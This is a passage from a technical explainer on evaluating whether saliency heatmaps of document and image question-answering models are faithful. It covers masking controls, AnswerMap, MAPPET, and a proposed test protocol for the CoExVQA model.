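In this invented example, the rule lowers the area from 0.55 to 0.50, which makes the heatmap look better. The rule would also hide any gain like the one in the CoExVQA experiment, so a test meant to find harmful patches has to keep the measured curve.

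Deletion and insertion normally use only the heatmap's ranking of the patches, although readers tend to assume that a strong colour means a strong influence. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report MAS, a score that compares the heatmap's values with how far the response's score falls. Suppose the first group of patches holds 50% of the heatmap's total value, but blurring it lowers the response's score by only 20% of the full range. MAS adds the difference, 0.3, to the deletion curve at that step as a penalty.

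### Building the map from answers

*AnswerMap* avoids the question of how internal activity relates to the output, because it builds the heatmap from the model's yes/no answers about separate strips of the image. With eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, the value of each cell is

cell value = p(yes for its row) · p(yes for its column)

where each p compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This takes 16 runs of the model, whereas occlusion takes 65 for the same grid. It also works on closed models, provided that they reveal these probabilities.

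Showing the model one strip at a time helps when evidence is duplicated, as with the two copies of the invoice total. Each copy can get a high score because the other is hidden.

Multiplying the row and column probabilities can also give blank cells a high score. Suppose the two copies of the sum are in different rows and different columns, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for each of the four strips. Both cells with a sum get 0.81, but so do the other two cells where these rows and columns cross, even if they are blank. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this limitation, which would matter on pages with many similar entries.

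The paper checks the map by asking the model to point at an object and measuring whether the map is high there. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, *AnswerMap* scored 0.82, occlusion 0.65 and the best attention layer 0.38. The score was 0.50 with strips from a blank image and 0.48 with strips from a different image, so the map depends on the image and not just the wording.

However, pointing and the strip questions both test whether the model can find something. A model can locate the total and still base its answer on something else. The deletion test described earlier, which greyed out the map's top cells, is therefore better evidence of faithfulness. Blurring the cells instead changed about the same share of answers, so the result doesn't depend on using grey squares.

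Gains in accuracy also need a control, as a further experiment shows. The model got 42 of 500 questions about text in photographs wrong. Adding an enlarged crop of the heatmap's highest-scoring area corrected 50% of these errors, but adding a random crop corrected 38%. The random crop would look useful if only corrections were counted, but it also spoiled 6% of the answers that had been right, compared with 4% for the heatmap crop, and so lowered accuracy overall.

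*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) masks whole layout elements in documents, such as text blocks, tables and images. Its method, MAPPET, measures how much each mask raises the perplexity of the answer and attributes the answer to the element with the largest rise. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If masking a table lowers the probability of every token from 0.8 to 0.2, the perplexity rises from 1.25 to 5.

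Masking whole elements avoids leaving half a word or number visible. The team used MAPPET to label the sources of 296,000 answers on 237,000 documents and found that even the most capable models often failed to locate the right element.

Like occlusion, MAPPET can fail when a page repeats the evidence. If the invoice's total appears on both the total line and the payment slip, masking either one may barely raise the perplexity. A tiny difference could then determine which of the two MAPPET selects, or even lead it to select an unrelated element. Masking elements in pairs would reveal the duplication, but a page with 20 elements has 190 pairs. Masking a whole table as one element also can't show which row the model used.

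The labels also depend on the model that computed the perplexity. Another model may read the total from the slip when the label names the total line, so its heatmap could be faithful and still differ from the *DocAttriBench* label.

### Combining two kinds of mask

In *Draft and Refine with Visual Experts*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) mask both relevant and irrelevant regions and combine the results in one score. A language model first turns the question into names of visible things, and a separate vision model, CLIPSeg, marks where they appear. The system then generates 16 random masks that favour either the most or the least relevant regions. By default, masks for relevant regions cover 25% of the image and masks for irrelevant regions cover 75%, but the main experiments adjusted these shares.

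The tested model answers again after each mask, and a sentence encoder measures how similar the new answer is in meaning to the original. With s for this similarity, the score is:

U = α · average(1 − s, relevant regions masked) + (1 − α) · average(s, irrelevant regions masked)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is higher when the relevance map is sharper. With α = 0.5, a model scores 0.8 if its answers have a similarity of 0.3 after the first kind of mask and 0.9 after the second.

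Combining the two averages into U loses information. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer under every mask, so s is always 1 and U is 0.5. U is also 0.5 for a model whose answer changes completely under every mask, because s is then always 0. Reporting the two averages separately would distinguish these models.

The score also tests whether the model responds to the regions CLIPSeg marks as relevant, not whether the model's own heatmap is faithful. Similarity in meaning is a poor measure for document questions, because a sentence encoder may rate 1,240.00 and 1,040.00 as almost the same.

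Jeong and colleagues use the score to decide which additional vision model should help with a question. On questions about text in photographs, the score's correlation with gains in accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 across seven models. They call their masking a heuristic whose effectiveness depends on the dataset and the share of the image masked.

### A protocol for the document model

A stricter test of CoExVQA would mask by the heatmap and the retriever map separately, add the missing controls and record what happens to every answer. It could proceed as follows:

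1. Run the model on the whole page and save its answer, the answer's log-probability, the heatmap and the answer box.
2. Select the top 10% of patches in the heatmap and, separately, the top 10% in the retriever map. With 512 patches, each selection has 51.
3. In separate runs, mask the heatmap selection, the retriever selection, the patches in both, those only in the heatmap selection and those only in the retriever selection. In a sixth run, mask everything outside the heatmap selection.
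4. For each of these masks, draw 20 random masks that cover the same number of patches with text and the same number without.
5. Carry out each run in two ways. In one, set only the heatmap scores to zero. In the other, blank the pixels before the first encoding, but insert the saved heatmap before the gate so that only the page content changes.
6. Let the decoder read its crop from the original page, and record the new answer, the log-probability of the original answer and the new answer box.
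7. Repeat the test with selections of 20% and 30%, and with models trained from other random seeds.

Masking a small selection of patches makes the random control more informative. Suppose a page has 250 patches containing text, and the heatmap's mask covers 51 patches, 45 of them with text. A random mask matched to hide the same number of text patches covers only 18% of the text. It will often miss the relevant line, whereas a mask based on a good heatmap should cover it. Larger selections are still necessary because the model may be able to answer from neighbouring patches when the mask is small.

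The box is the most direct thing to measure, since masks applied before the gate can change CoExVQA's answer only by changing the crop. An analyst can compare two boxes by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

The table shows how to interpret each run. "Effect" means how often boxes move, how often answers flip, and how far the log-probability falls, for both right and wrong answers.

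| Run | Evidence for faithfulness | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap selection masked | Much larger effect than the random masks | No larger effect than the random masks |
| Retriever selection masked | Smaller effect than masking the heatmap selection | Larger effect than masking the heatmap selection |
| Patches in both masked | Larger effect than the random masks, though the retriever map may deserve the credit | No larger effect than the random masks |
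| Patches only in the heatmap selection masked | Larger effect than the random masks | No larger effect than the random masks |
| Patches only in the retriever selection masked | No larger effect than the random masks | Larger effect, because the heatmap misses patches the model uses |
| Everything outside the heatmap selection masked | Most boxes and answers stay the same | Many change, even if accuracy rises |

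The fourth and fifth runs are the most useful because they mask patches on which the maps disagree. Both selections start with 51 patches, so the two masks are always the same size after the shared patches are removed. Suppose masking the patches that only the heatmap ranks high moves 25% of the boxes, masking those that only the retriever map ranks high moves 8%, and the random masks move 7%. The heatmap would then mark something that the model uses and the retriever map misses. If the first two figures were reversed, the published result for the overlap patches could be mostly due to the retriever map.

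Changed answers in the last run count against the heatmap even when they are improvements, as in FPVG.

The protocol is practical for a model of this size. Six masks and 20 controls for each, all run in two ways, require 252 masked runs. One pass over the validation questions with cropping took Indrehus and colleagues about 56 minutes on a single graphics processor, so one selection size would take about ten days, or about two days with a sample of 1,000 questions. Training the extra models would take more time.

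Repeating the test on PFL-DocVQA, a collection about six times as large as DocVQA, would also help because more of the answers would come from boxes in the right place. On PFL-DocVQA, CoExVQA answered 61% of the questions correctly, and its boxes covered 76% of the answer area on average.

### Using another question's heatmap

Setting heatmap scores to zero shows whether the scores matter, but not whether they direct the model to a particular place. Substituting the heatmap from another question about the same page can show this. DocVQA suits this test because its validation pages have about four questions each.

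Suppose question A asks for the total on the invoice and question B for the date. The analyst runs both questions and saves the heatmaps, H_A and H_B. The analyst then runs question A again but inserts H_B before the gate:

b = P_A(gate(E_A, H_B), Q_A)

The embeddings E_A and the question Q_A stay the same, so only the heatmap differs. Pix2Struct draws the question onto the page, so the analyst may need to realign the maps if one question takes up more space than the other.

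If the answer box moves from the total to the date, that would be strong evidence that the heatmap directs the model's search in the way its colours suggest. If the box stays on the total, the model can find the total from the question and the embeddings alone, which would count against the heatmap's faithfulness. If the box moves to an unrelated place, the heatmap affects the answer, but not in the way a reader would assume. Using a heatmap from another page as a control shows how often boxes move towards the date by chance.

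The test works only if the two heatmaps differ. If CoExVQA's heatmap mostly separates print from blank paper, H_A and H_B will be almost identical and the box will not move. The analyst therefore has to report how similar the maps are. High similarity would be evidence that the heatmap depends little on the question.

Substituting another heatmap has an advantage over using zeros, because the model itself produced every value in the new heatmap, though the combination of heatmap and question is still unusual.

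Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran a similar test on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. They replaced each enlarged crop with one from the wrong place and kept the written reasoning fixed. Accuracy barely changed and in some cases rose slightly, whereas inserting mistakes into the written reasoning had a much larger effect. They concluded that the models largely ignored the crops.

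Their result may understate the role of the crops, because some of the fixed text may describe what the original crop showed and let the model answer from the text. CoExVQA writes no reasoning, so a test that substitutes its heatmap wouldn't have this problem.

### Changing the content

Instead of removing a figure, an analyst can change it and see whether the answer follows. On the invoice, this separates two models that blanking can't distinguish:

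| Change to the page | Model that reads the total line | Model that reads the payment slip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,240.00 | 1,240.00 |
| Total line blanked | 1,240.00, now from the slip | 1,240.00 |
| Total line changed to 1,310.00 | 1,310.00 | 1,240.00 |
| Payment slip changed to 1,310.00 | 1,240.00 | 1,310.00 |

If the heatmap marks only the total line, an answer of 1,310.00 in the third row supports it, and an answer of 1,240.00 counts against it. The reverse is true in the fourth row. More generally, if the heatmap is faithful, changing the relevant figure inside the marked area should change the answer to match, and changes outside that area should not affect the answer. The analyst has to compare the answer with the new figure, because the dataset's reference answer still contains the old one.

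Editing a value on the page gives stronger evidence than blanking it out, because the tester can predict a specific new answer rather than only that something may change. A damaged or confused model could give many wrong answers, but it would rarely produce the expected 1,310.00 by accident. The edited page also still looks like an ordinary invoice, which reduces the risk of missingness bias.

For CoExVQA, changing a number mostly tests the decoder, which can read only what is inside the answer box. Changing labels is a better test of the heatmap. Suppose the heatmap marks the label "Total due", and the analyst swaps it with the label "Subtotal" two lines above. If the model uses the label to find the sum, the answer box should move up to the line that now says "Total due". If the box stays, the model probably relies on something else, such as the sum's position near the bottom of the list.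 If the heatmap doesn't mark the labels but the box moves, the heatmap misses evidence the model uses. Blanking the label could also move the box, but wouldn't show whether the model had read the label or was reacting to the gap.

Edits also have side effects. A new total may no longer match the list of items, and a different typeface may itself influence the model. As a control, the analyst can use the same editing tool to replace some text with identical text. Any change in the model's answers must then come from the editing itself. The analyst should also keep the new text about as long as the old, so that the layout stays the same.

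Similar edits can test what a model writes about its own reasoning. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 finding that a model writing "let me check the figure again" rarely detects when someone has swapped the figure.
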